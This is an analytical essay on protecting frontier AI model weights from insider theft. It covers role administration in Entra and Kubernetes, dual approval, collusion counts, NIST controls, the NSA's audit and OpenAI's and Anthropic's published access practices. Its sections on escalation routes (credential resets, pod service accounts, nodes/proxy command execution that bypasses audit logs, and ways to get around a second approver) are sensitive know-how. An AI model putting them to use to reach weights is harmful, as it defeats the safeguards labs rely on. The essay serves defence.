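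An administrator who can change a person's credentials may be able to sign in as that person and use all of their permissions. Entra therefore restricts who can reset its own administrators' credentials. For example, only a Global Administrator or a Privileged Authentication Administrator can reset the password of a Privileged Role Administrator. Owners of role-assignable groups have the same protection because, as Microsoft explains, a password administrator could otherwise take over an owner's account and join the group.

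A researcher with no administrative role has much less protection, however valuable the files they can read. Microsoft's table of password-reset permissions lists six kinds of administrator, including the help desk, who can reset an ordinary user's password. Only the two most powerful kinds can reset the password of someone in a role-assignable group, even if that person has no administrative role. A lab could therefore protect the people who read its weights by placing them in such a group. A second sign-in factor also helps, but an Authentication Administrator can reset that too for ordinary users.

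**Service accounts.** An Application Administrator in Entra can add credentials to an application and then act as it. Microsoft warns that this may give the administrator more power than their own roles do. If the lab's training application can read the checkpoints, so can anyone who can create a credential for it. An Authentication Administrator may also be able to read them by taking over the account of the application's owner and using it to take over the application.

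In Kubernetes, permission to start a program can have the same effect. A pod can run as any service account in its namespace, so anyone who can create pods can do whatever those accounts may do. Users with the built-in "edit" role, for example, can't view or change role bindings, but they can run pods as any service account in the namespace. A lab that runs training and everyday experiments in one namespace may therefore give every experimenter access to the weights. The Kubernetes project advises using separate namespaces for work that needs different levels of trust, and describes boundaries within a namespace as weak.

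The Kubernetes documentation ranks the ways of granting roles to service accounts by safety, with a separate account for each application as the safest. Less safe choices include granting the role to the namespace's default account, which programs use unless someone assigns them another, or to every service account in the namespace. Granting WeightRead in either of these ways would add only a single line to the list of bindings but give an unknown number of programs access.

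Some users can also act under another identity without its credentials. Kubernetes has long had an "impersonate" permission for this. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, someone allowed to impersonate a user could do anything that user could. Kubernetes 1.36 turns on a test version of a more limited form by default.

**Deployment pipelines.** A pipeline is software that installs and updates other software. It may have to assign roles, for instance to let a new virtual machine read storage, so many pipelines are made Owners. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization*, a practitioner's blog post, describes organisations with many non-human Owners and says that checks on how people use these accounts can become very complex. Anyone who can change what such a pipeline does can grant access through it. Microsoft recommends a condition that lets the pipeline assign only the roles it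 needs to.

Microsoft goes further in its general advice. It treats any system that can manage or broker privileged roles as part of the control plane, the most sensitive layer of an organisation's systems, and says that only equally trusted systems should administer it. By this standard, a service account that adds people to Research and the ticketing system that sends it instructions both need as much protection as Ben's own account.

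**Encryption keys.** If the checkpoints are encrypted, someone who can grant use of the key partly controls who can get access to the weights, but won't appear in the storage system's list. Azure has a separate role, Key Vault Data Access Administrator, that lets its holder assign roles for keys and other secrets but not appoint Owners. Microsoft recommends it for separating duties. In the example lab, Cleo could control access to the storage while another administrator controlled access to the key, so a reader would need a grant from each. This works only if readers need their own permission to use the key. If the storage service decrypts files for anyone allowed to open them, Cleo's grant is enough.

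Deleting a person's account doesn't necessarily remove their role bindings. According to the Kubernetes documentation, if the bindings remain, a new account with the same name inherits the deleted user's rights. A reviewer who skips the names of former employees would miss these bindings.

### Disclosed weaknesses

The Kubernetes permission nodes/proxy can grant more access than an administrator intends. Monitoring tools have used it to read the data they need from the kubelet, the program that manages the pods on each machine. But even read-only access to nodes/proxy lets its holder run commands in every pod on the machine. These commands bypass both the audit log and the checks that Kubernetes applies to new requests.

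The blog post *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production* reports that monitoring products had routinely used read access to nodes/proxy for five years. In a cluster that serves a model, anyone who took control of such a product might have been able to copy the weights from a running pod. In January 2026, Kubernetes strengthened its warning to state that this access is not read-only. Kubernetes' 2024 proposal, *KEP-2862*, introduced narrower permissions for the kubelet, which became stable in version 1.36. Clusters with old bindings remain exposed until an administrator replaces those bindings.

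Control of Entra can spread beyond Microsoft's cloud in a similar way. ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* describes a risk that its author reported to Microsoft, which is that an attacker could use a Global Administrator's power to take control of Azure. The attacker may then be able to reach a company's own Active Directory, which manages accounts on its internal network, if the Active Directory servers run as virtual machines in Azure. A lab that keeps its weights on its own machines could therefore still depend on its Entra administrators. The article describes what many companies' configurations allow, not a recorded theft.

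Another weakness was in Kubernetes' built-in roles. In clusters created before version 1.22, users with the "edit" or "admin" role could change the records that direct network traffic to a service. According to Kubernetes, they could use this to expose internal addresses and get around network controls. The developers removed the permission from both roles in new clusters, but clusters upgraded from earlier versions keep it. Granting "edit" in an older cluster therefore gives more access than granting it in a new one.

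## Separating, approving and reviewing grants

Even if a lab limits which roles Cleo may grant and to whom, she can still give an eligible researcher access to the weights without anyone else's approval. The lab can also keep administrators from using the access they grant and require a second person's consent before a grant takes effect. How well these safeguards work depends on who may change the rules and whether anyone checks the grants later.

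### Administrators who can't use what they grant

Designers of shared computers were dealing with this problem by the 1970s. Each file had a list of the people who could use it, and someone had to control changes to the list. If only the file's creator could change the list, nobody could stand in when that person fell ill. Some designs therefore used a hierarchy, with a system administrator above the department administrators. Someone could then always step in, but anyone who could change lists at one level could add themselves to every list below it, and the hierarchy did nothing to prevent them from abusing that power.

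Removing an administrator's own access achieves little if they can restore it themselves. Under a stricter rule in David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model for protecting business data, whoever certifies a program for use on certain data may not run that program.

Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, drew on this work and described such conflicts as overlaps between sets. A rule that gives authority has subjects, who may act, and targets, which they may act on. If the same person may perform two conflicting operations on one object, such as entering a payment and signing the cheque for it, the rules create a conflict of duties. If the subjects are among their own targets, they manage themselves. Moffett and Sloman thought this might be acceptable for software that configures itself, but not for a manager who signs their own expenses.

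For weight access, the lab has to rule out two overlaps:

members(WeightAdmin) ∩ holders(read checkpoints) = ∅

members(WeightAdmin) ∩ eligible(WeightRead) = ∅

Here eligible(WeightRead) is the set of people who meet R3's condition. The first line means Cleo can't read the weights now, and the second means she can't use R3 to add herself later. If she were also a researcher, she would satisfy the first line but not the second. Telling her not to add herself would be a weaker safeguard. Moffett and Sloman observe that instructions have often failed to stop people acting on a conflict of interest, so an organisation may have to remove the authority itself.

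Kubernetes' default rule, that administrators may grant only what they hold, takes the opposite approach and makes every weight administrator a weight reader. Suppose a lab has 20 researchers who need the weights and three administrators who grant access to them:

| | Administrators grant only what they hold | Administrators can't use what they grant |
|---|---|---|
| People who can read the weights | 23 | 20 |
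| What a dishonest administrator needs | Nothing more | A willing recipient |
| New role assignment for a reviewer to notice | None | One |
| What colluding administrators can give an outsider | Only access that one of them already has | Any access that their rules let them assign |

The second arrangement suits model weights better, because a thief needs an accomplice and leaves a record. Its drawback, shown in the last row, is that an administrator can create access that nobody in the colluding group had before. A second approver makes that harder.

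### Grants that need two people

Suppose the lab makes Omar its second approver. A second approver must consent to a grant before it takes effect, and can't be the requester or the administrator. Omar manages research projects but isn't in Research, Audit or WeightRead. He is the only member of a new administrative role, WeightApprover.

The definition of an action by Jha and colleagues already covers this arrangement. Each action σ has a set of initiators, init(σ), all of whom must take part. For the action that adds Dan to WeightRead:

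Old R3: init(σ) = {Cleo}

New R3: init(σ) = {Cleo, Omar}

A group of people can carry out a series of actions only if it includes every initiator of every action. Under the new R3, administrator a and approver b can add user u to WeightRead if:

- a is in WeightAdmin, and u is in Research but not in Audit
- b is in WeightApprover
- a, b and u are three different people, and b didn't make the request

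The collusion number rises by one wherever Dan starts:

| Dan's roles at the start | Old R3 | New R3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3: Ana, Ben, Cleo | 4: Ana, Ben, Cleo, Omar |
| Staff | 2: Ben, Cleo | 3: Ben, Cleo, Omar |
| Staff, Research | 1: Cleo | 2: Cleo, Omar |

Across the lab, the number of people needed to grant access rises from one to two, but that number includes people who act honestly. If Cleo falsely tells Omar that Dan has joined the pretraining team, and Omar can't check, he may consent in good faith. Omar should therefore confirm the need with someone Cleo doesn't control, such as Dan's manager.

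It also matters who chooses the approver. If any second administrator could approve, Cleo could look for the most careless one. One early proposal gave each access list a setting that determined what happened when someone tried to change the list. The system could record the person's name, hold the change for a day, hold it until any second person attempted the same change, or hold it until a particular person agreed. Omar's consent is an example of the last option.

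Suppose each of five approvers has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a certain bad request from Cleo, independently of the others. If she may ask them in turn until one agrees, her chance of success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the system picks one approver and a refusal is final, her chance is 5%.

### How one insider can get around the second approver

The collusion number falls back to one if Cleo has any of three other powers:

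- **Appointing approvers.** She can put a willing colleague in WeightApprover. The colleague had no administrative power at the start and so doesn't count as an insider.
- **Editing the approval rule.** She can turn it off, or exempt Dan from it.
- **Resetting Omar's credentials.** She can sign in as him and approve her own grant. The software sees two accounts, but only one person has acted.

Other administrators may have the same powers. Let act(x) be the set of insiders who can act in x's place, including x. For an eligible researcher, the collusion number stays at two only if

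act(Cleo) ∩ act(Omar) = ∅

and no single insider can change the rules or grant the permission by another route. Suppose Ana, who manages accounts, can reset both passwords. She then belongs to both sets and can give out weight access without either Cleo or Omar. If she can reset only Omar's password, she still needs Cleo. In Microsoft Entra, a role-assignable group would keep the help desk away from both accounts, but one Global Administrator could still reset both.

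Another weakness is that a second person's approval is needed only for the actions the lab specifies. If Ben can attach "read checkpoints" to Research, he can give every researcher weight access without Omar's consent. The lab should therefore require two initiators for every change that adds anyone to holders(read checkpoints), whether it affects a role's members, its permissions or its place in the hierarchy.

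Software can't work out by itself which powers are dangerous together. Moffett and Sloman point out that a program can see that two rules contradict each other without knowing what they are about, but can't tell that entering a payment conflicts with signing the cheque. They conclude that the organisation has to list the conflicting pairs. For weight access, the list would include these:

| Power | Who must not have it | Risk |
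|---|---|---|
| Approving a grant of WeightRead | The requester, administrator or recipient of that grant | Someone approves their own grant |
| Appointing approvers or changing the approval rule | Anyone who can grant or approve | One person replaces the approver or removes the requirement |
| Resetting Omar's credentials | Anyone who can act as Cleo | One person acts as two |
| Moving or deleting the logs | Anyone with one of the other powers | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |

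Control of the logs affects whether the lab finds out about collusion, though not the collusion number. Cleo and Omar could add Dan to WeightRead, let him copy the weights and remove him the same evening. UA lists only current members, so the next day the log would be the only evidence within the role system that Dan had been a member.

Sofia can still change any of this alone. The lab can reduce its reliance on her by giving control of the approval policy to a group of n officers and requiring at least m of them to agree to each change. In Jha and colleagues' terms, this replaces one action with a separate action for each possible set of m officers.

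| Officers who must agree | Smallest group that can misuse the power | Absences that still allow a change | Refusals that block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Requiring two of three officers to approve a policy change is probably enough if grants themselves need only two people, since a stricter rule wouldn't increase the number of people who would have to collude to grant improper access. The same requirement must apply to changes in the group's membership, or one officer could replace the other two. Neither rule helps if the person who runs the underlying database can edit the policy directly.

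### Matching controls in the NIST catalogue

NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) includes counterparts to most of these safeguards. The list of changes in the current release, 5.2.0 (August 2025), includes none of the controls below.

| Control | What it requires | In the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorised people approve chosen commands or actions | Cleo and Omar grant WeightRead |
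| AC-5, separation of duties | Different people carry out conflicting duties | Neither Cleo nor Omar runs the log system |
| AC-6(1), access to security functions | Only named people or roles may use chosen security functions and information | Only the officers may edit the approval policy |
| CM-5(4), dual authorization for changes | Two qualified people approve and implement changes to chosen parts of a system | Two officers change R3 or the approval rule |
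| AU-9(5), dual authorization for audit records | Two people authorise the movement or deletion of chosen records | Nobody alone can delete the record of a grant |
| AC-2, account management | The organisation reviews accounts at set intervals and responds to transfers and departures | Dan loses weight access when he moves to sales |
| AC-6(7), review of user privileges | The organisation checks at set intervals whether people still need their privileges, and removes those they don't need | Reviewers check everyone who can read the weights |

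NIST says in its guidance on AC-5 that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions such as logging. It also warns that conflicts can span several systems, so a lab that checks its cloud platform and its log system separately could miss a conflict between them.

Of NIST's two main controls on dual authorization, AC-3(2) requires only that both people be authorised. Under CM-5(4), NIST expects both to be accountable and to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. A lab would do well to apply this higher standard to grants too, since a second approver who can't judge a request adds little. AC-3(2) also doesn't require the approvers to be independent of the recipient, so the lab has to add its own ban on self-approval.

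Most of these controls leave blanks for the organisation to fill in. NIST lets it decide which audit records need two people, and the AC-2 text from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lets it decide how often to review accounts. FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills in some blanks for cloud providers. In AC-6(1), for instance, it specifies all security-relevant information that isn't publicly available. An AI developer that fills in its own blanks could satisfy AC-3(2) by requiring two people to erase a backup, and still let one administrator grant access to weights.

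More specific guidance may follow. NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 controls for AI in the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which may cover model weights, among other components. NIST also plans to map the controls to its existing advice for AI developers.

### Approval features in existing platforms

Microsoft Entra's approval step for privileged roles fits AC-3(2), but a Privileged Role Administrator can change the step's settings without anyone else's approval. The lab could prevent this by applying CM-5(4) to those settings.

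Identity management software from Broadcom separates powers over a role instead. A role's owner can modify it, its administrator can assign it to users and to other administrators, and its members can use it. The lab could make Sofia the owner of WeightRead, Cleo its administrator and the pretraining researchers its members. However, the software lets one person hold more than one of these positions, so the lab would have to keep them separate itself. Cleo could also still assign the role alone, whereas application administrators at Dresdner Bank needed a second person's consent for every change.

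If a platform has no approval step for sensitive grants, a lab can build one. It can take the power to assign WeightRead away from Cleo and make a service account the only one that can assign it, and that account acts only after both Cleo and Omar have agreed. Anyone who can change the code the account runs, or sign in as the account, can assign WeightRead without their agreement, so the lab must also require two people for either action.

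### Expiry, recertification and alerts

Approval, like R3's conditions, applies only when a role is granted. An expiry date limits how long Dan can keep access he no longer needs. On that date, Dan loses the role unless Cleo and Omar grant it again, and his new request must meet R3's condition as it stands then. Extending or removing an expiry date must count as a new grant, or one administrator could make a temporary grant permanent.

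A shorter term removes unneeded access sooner but creates more work. If people change jobs at random times during the term, and nobody renews access for those who have moved, a lab with 20 weight readers could expect this:

| Term | Longest time with unneeded access | Average time | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 243 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 81 |
| 1 year | 365 days | About 183 days | 20 |

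Recertification is a periodic review in which someone confirms that each person still needs their access. It usually differs from expiry in what happens if nobody acts: an expired grant ends, while an unreviewed one continues. A careless reviewer can also confirm access that should have ended. If reviews take place every T days, and a reviewer notices an unneeded grant with probability d each time, then the average time until removal is:

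T × (1/d − 1/2)

With quarterly reviews and a reviewer who notices half of the unneeded grants, an unneeded grant lasts about 135 days on average. Expiry after 90 days would end it sooner, unless people renewed access automatically. A lab can also make removal the default, so that people lose access unless the reviewer confirms them.

The reviewer should be someone other than the people who made the grants, since Omar is unlikely to be the best judge of his own approvals. The list must also go beyond WeightRead's direct members to include everyone who can read the checkpoints by any route, including service accounts and the people who control them. Part of the work needs no judgement. If approved(p) is the set of people and accounts with a current, properly approved grant of permission p, a program can compute:

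unexplained(p) = holders(p) ∖ approved(p)

Anything in this set got access outside the approval process. If Ben attached "read checkpoints" to Research, nearly every researcher would appear in the set at once. The program needs a copy of the approval records that Cleo and Omar can't edit.

Neither kind of review can recover a copy of the model weights that Dan made before he was removed from WeightRead. An alert helps only if it arrives early enough for someone to act on it. For changes to the rules, the lab can combine alerts with the one-day delay from the early proposal for access lists. When someone changes R3, appoints an approver or turns off logging, the system notifies people who can't make such changes, and the change takes effect a day later unless one of them objects. Rule changes are rarely urgent, so the delay causes little disruption. A reset of Omar's credentials could likewise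 suspend his power to approve for a day.

### Privileged access at the NSA after 2013

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried several of these measures on a large scale. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. The agency responded with 40 measures called Secure-the-Net. In June 2015, it told two congressional committees that it had completed 34 of them.

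The US Defense Department's inspector general then examined seven of the measures that concerned privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), has since been declassified with many passages blacked out.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| A tiered model of system administration | Effective |
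| Counting system administrators and removing access they didn't need | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage authentication for system administration | Partly implemented |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Reducing the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reducing the number of people who may transfer data with removable media | Not effective |

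The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users is the closest to recertification. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the agency didn't know beforehand how many it had. Officials had used a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. Between July and September 2013, the agency removed privileged access from many, but not all, of these users and made them request it again by email, with a justification.

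The number of privileged users then rose steadily as people re-enrolled. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on the audit, said the agency had culled its system administrators. The auditors confirmed that it had removed access from people who didn't need it, but they found no overall reduction in privileged users. The agency had used the new count as evidence of a reduction and should have used it as the starting point for one.

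Much the same happened with the NSA's list of people allowed to transfer data, which had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In January 2014, the agency required everyone to reapply. It then compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it couldn't support, called the difference a reduction and declared the measure complete. The number of approved people rose throughout the next 12 months.

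The inspector general recommended that approvers use consistent processes based on mission needs, and that the agency periodically compare the number of privileged users with the number it needs. Agency officials agreed with the recommendations, but the auditors found that the officials hadn't specified how they would make approvals consistent. The officials also said that they had acted quickly because of the urgency after the breach, and that no measures could eliminate the insider threat.

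The published text is stronger evidence about record-keeping than about whether approvers were careless. The numbers may have risen because the agency's work grew, and the text doesn't show how many requests approvers accepted that they should have refused. An organisation that doesn't know who has access before a review can't tell afterwards whether the review removed anyone, so an AI lab should save a complete list of the people and accounts with weight access before its first recertification.

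The measure requiring two people to enter a data centre had a different weakness. The auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. A second person at the door offers less protection if anyone inside can reach the machines. The auditors didn't choose the sites by statistical sampling, so other sites may have been better or worse.

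### Approval fatigue and delay

People who approve many routine requests may stop reading them. The number of requests depends mostly on how many people have access. With 20 weight readers and a 90-day term, Omar would see 81 renewals a year, or about one every three working days. If a lab gave all 300 of its researchers access for 30 days at a time, he would see 3,650 a year, or about 15 every working day. Reducing the number of readers is therefore also one of the better ways to keep approvers from tiring of requests.

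Two tired approvers can be little better than one. If Cleo overlooks 10% of unjustified requests and Omar independently overlooks 10%, only 1% get past both. But suppose that, four times out of five, Omar assumes Cleo has checked and agrees without looking. Then 8.2% get past both:

0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.082

Cleo and Omar would be less likely to make the same mistakes if the lab had them check different things. Software could check R3's condition, while Cleo confirms the person's identity and Omar asks the person's manager which task requires the weights and for how long. Written criteria would also address the inconsistency that the inspector general found at the NSA.

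A lab can measure how well Omar screens requests by occasionally sending him one he should refuse, set up so that approving it has no effect. If he refuses 20 out of 20 such requests, the lab can be 95% confident that he would wrongly approve fewer than about 14% of similar ones, provided he can't recognise the tests. A few refusals are weak evidence, so the lab would have to run the tests for some time.

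NIST suggests rotating dual authorization duties to make collusion less likely. Rotation can separate two people who are colluding, but it also gives Cleo more approvers to try over a year, and a new approver may know less about the researchers' work. For a role with few members, a small group of well-informed approvers seems better than a large rotation.

These rules can also delay access. Practitioners have described how pressure to grant access quickly in financial firms leads people to share passwords, which would defeat every rule described here. If Omar is away for 30 of 250 working days and has no deputy, nobody can get weight access on 12% of working days. With a deputy who is away equally often and at unrelated times, that falls to about 1.4%, or three to four days a year.

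Moffett and Sloman describe a common arrangement for security administrators, in which the backup always has the authority but normally refers requests to the main administrator, and takes over only when that person is unavailable. For weight access, the lab should have the system enforce this, because otherwise Cleo could choose whichever approver was easier to persuade. Cleo also shouldn't be able to mark Omar as absent.

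NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to authorise an action when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. For model weights, the urgent step is usually to revoke access, which one person should be able to do. A training run that fails at night may be an exception, if an engineer needs to open a checkpoint to repair the run. Cleo and Omar can prepare for that by approving access in advance for the engineers on duty and having it expire when their shift ends.

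## How AI developers decide who gets access to weights

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how their staff get access to model weights. At both companies, someone other than the requester must approve a request. The descriptions are short, and the companies withhold details that could help an attacker, so the approval step is better documented than who controls it.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

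OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) covers the systems in which the company trains its models. They run on Azure, with Entra ID for identities and Kubernetes for managing the work, so the limits of those platforms apply to OpenAI too. On top of them, OpenAI built a service called AccessManager. A researcher who needs a sensitive resource gets access in five steps:

1. The researcher searches AccessManager for the resource, such as a storage account.
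2. A language model, GPT-4 at the time, suggests roles that would give access to it.
3. The researcher requests one of these roles.
4. AccessManager passes the request to the approvers that a policy names.
5. If they agree, the researcher holds the role for a set period and then loses it unless they renew it.

Policies can be strict or flexible, depending on the resource. For storage that contains model weights, OpenAI requires multi-party approval.

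An AccessManager policy works much like a can_assign rule, and the approvers it names in effect hold an administrative role. OpenAI doesn't state who writes the policies or who decides what each role permits. Someone with either power could undo the approval rule. For example, someone who decides what roles permit could attach permission to read the weight storage to an ordinary role, just as Ben could attach "read checkpoints" to Research. People could then reach the weights under the ordinary role's easier policy.

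OpenAI uses GPT-4's suggestions to try to direct people to narrower roles, because those who can't find the right role tend to ask for a broad one. The model only makes suggestions, so the researcher can catch a bad one when choosing a role, and approvers can catch it later if the policy requires several of them. The approvers are probably the better check, because a researcher has little reason to turn down a role that permits too much. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the model suggests the wrong role.

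OpenAI also guards against changes made outside AccessManager. It defines its infrastructure in code, and several people must approve any code before it goes live. Software then enforces the approved configuration, usually several times a day. If role assignments are part of that configuration, a grant an administrator made by hand would disappear within hours. The recipient might copy the weights before then, so OpenAI's blocking of outgoing network traffic to unapproved destinations also matters.

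The company allows exceptions when research needs them and compensates with other controls. Anthropic also has exceptions, and in 2025 it listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps. A lab reviewing weight access should list every exception alongside the members of WeightRead, since each may be another way to reach the files.

### OpenAI's later commitments

In 2025, OpenAI published its approach to security for OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with foreign governments. The company promised that no person or organisation would get access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval, so a partner government can't admit its own staff on its own authority. OpenAI doesn't state which of its employees decide, or how many must agree. The promise also depends on physical security, because people who run a data centre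 may be able to reach the machines without having a role in the access-control system.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes multi-party approval and detailed logging among the controls that protect unreleased weights. Under the framework, only authorised staff may have interface access, which lets them work with the weights through software that limits what they can do. OpenAI rate-limits this access and regularly reviews the access controls, though it doesn't state how often.

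OpenAI's wording is weaker on grants of access. OpenAI monitors the use of interface access, but writes only that it "may" monitor and log the provisioning of that access. A reviewer trying to find out who gave access to whom most needs a log of grants.

The chief information security officer, the general counsel and several other senior officers and bodies may propose amendments to the framework, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company, and publishes its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders should find out if OpenAI drops its commitment to multi-party approval. These rules don't cover AccessManager's policies, so OpenAI could change who may approve a request without public notice.

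### Anthropic's two-party control

In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended a similar design, in which nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. People must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic noted that major technology companies already used this design widely, and argued that even new AI labs without large resources could adopt it.

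In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan to limit access to model weights. The company would replace persistent, high-privilege access with temporary access that carried only the permissions each person needed. It also planned tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights, which would reduce the number of access requests.

By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced two-party control as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of safeguards. An employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key, justifies the request and gets a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. Access expires automatically after a limited period.

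Other controls make a stolen account less useful. According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, and only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain weights. The systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid.

Approving each use keeps access short, but it creates more work than approving a role for months. If 20 researchers in the example lab each opened the weights once every working day, they would make about 5,000 requests a year. With a 90-day term, they would need about 81 renewals a year. Anthropic's planned research tools could therefore reduce approvers' work as well as improve security, since people who don't open the weight files don't have to request access.

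The name "two-party control" can also make the protection sound stronger than it is, because one of the two parties is the person requesting access. Suppose Dan, a researcher who is allowed to request access, wants to steal the weights. Under Anthropic's published description, he needs one dishonest approver, so the collusion number is one. Under the example lab's new R3, both Cleo and Omar must agree, so the number is two. OpenAI's "multi-party approval" could mean either arrangement.

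It also matters who may act as the second party, because if researchers can approve one another's requests, two of them can exchange approvals and both get the weights without an administrator. In the example lab, Omar can't exchange approvals this way because he isn't in Research and so can't receive WeightRead.

### How the published rules compare

| Source | Who approves | Number of people | Expiry | Periodic review | Who may change the approval rule |
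|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Approvers named in a policy | "Multi-party" | After a set period, unless renewed | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2025, for partner countries | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Auditing, at no stated interval | Not stated |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Not stated | "Multi-party" | Not stated | Regular, for interface access | Not stated |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A second party | The requester and one other | Automatic | Not stated | Not stated |
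| Anthropic, February 2026 | A second employee | The requester and one other | Not stated for grants; privileged sessions last an hour | Not stated | Not stated |

A company may have a control even where the table lists it as "Not stated". Anthropic removed some of the content on two-party control from the February 2026 report for public safety reasons, according to a footnote to that entry. The last column is still the most important gap for an outsider, because a person who can edit the approval rule on their own can get around it.

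Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have also published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies, including these four. It lists weight security as a common element and defines it as measures to keep unauthorised actors from getting the weights. A commitment of this kind does not specify who decides which people are authorised.

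In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported reducing standing access, which people or programs hold all the time instead of requesting when needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists fewer standing privileges among the changes to its research environment. Neither company gives the number of accounts before or after, so outsiders can't judge the size of the reduction. The NSA's auditors had the same difficulty after 2013 because the agency had no reliable starting count.

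### Insiders whom the safeguards don't aim to stop

Anthropic divides insiders into two groups based on their access to systems that process model weights. Basic insiders have neither permanent nor temporary access, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. The ASL-3 security standard covers only basic insiders.

In the example lab, everyone who meets R3's condition can request WeightRead, so every researcher outside Audit would count as a sophisticated insider. Two-party control would still apply to them, but the standard doesn't claim that the controls would stop one of them from stealing the weights.

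Identity administrators fit this definition poorly. Cleo can't read the weights, and she can't request them because she isn't in Research. The definition is based only on an insider's own access, so she would count as a basic insider even though she can help give the weights to someone else. A lab that used this definition should add a third group for people who can grant access or change the rules for granting it.

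Anthropic broadened the exclusion in May 2025. Before then, according to the changelog for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. In February 2026, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made. RAND's third security level, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders.

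Access by people outside the company is also disputed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude models on their clouds, so their staff may be able to reach systems that hold the weights. One commenter on the online post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argued that executives at these companies could have the motive and the ability to misuse that position. Another, writing on Anthropic's behalf, replied that the May 2025 change had put this threat outside the policy's scope.

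Anthropic does set conditions for its partners. They must have security controls equivalent to its own, which include role-based access, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval of access to deployed models. This is important because a thief needs only one copy. If E is the set of environments that hold the weights, and c(e) is the collusion number in environment e, then:

c(weight access) = min { c(e) : e ∈ E }

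If unauthorized access to the weights would take three colluding insiders in a lab's own systems but only one in a partner's storage, then one insider is enough to get the weights.

### What standards and laws add

RAND's recommendations are more specific than the developers' descriptions because they include limits on how many people should have each kind of access. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how a person gets access but not how many people have it. A two-person rule provides much less protection if any of a thousand people may make or approve a request.

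The companies' other measures partly follow RAND's approach, which limits what people can do even after they are validly granted access. OpenAI restricts the rate of interface access. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems where its weights are stored, so that copying a very large file would take longer and be easier to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary in May 2025.

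California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Anthropic, it requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law also covers incident reports and whistleblower protections, but lets developers choose how to carry out their safety measures. Anthropic argues that mandatory publication prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, but this is true only of commitments specific enough to check. A developer that promises "multi-party approval", for example, could reduce the number of approvers from three to two without changing its published framework.

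OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both this law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the Code's signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components where appropriate. The Code doesn't define what access is appropriate, so each developer has to decide how to reconcile this commitment with keeping the number of people who can read the weights small.

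### Outside evaluators

Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in its safeguards. Most of this work doesn't require the weight files. Hurel and colleagues, whose report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts, use three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Weight access? |
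|---|---|---|
| Black box | Send queries and read the answers | No |
| Grey box | Also see some internal data and adjust the model through further training | Usually not |
| White box | Inspect the whole model, including its weights and training data | Yes |

Evaluators can also learn a good deal from documents and staff. Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report.

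Even an evaluator who uses a model without its usual safeguards has less power than someone who holds the weights. Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Fable 5 has additional filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anthropic can withdraw an invitation, but a thief who copied the weights of either model would have both, without the filters.

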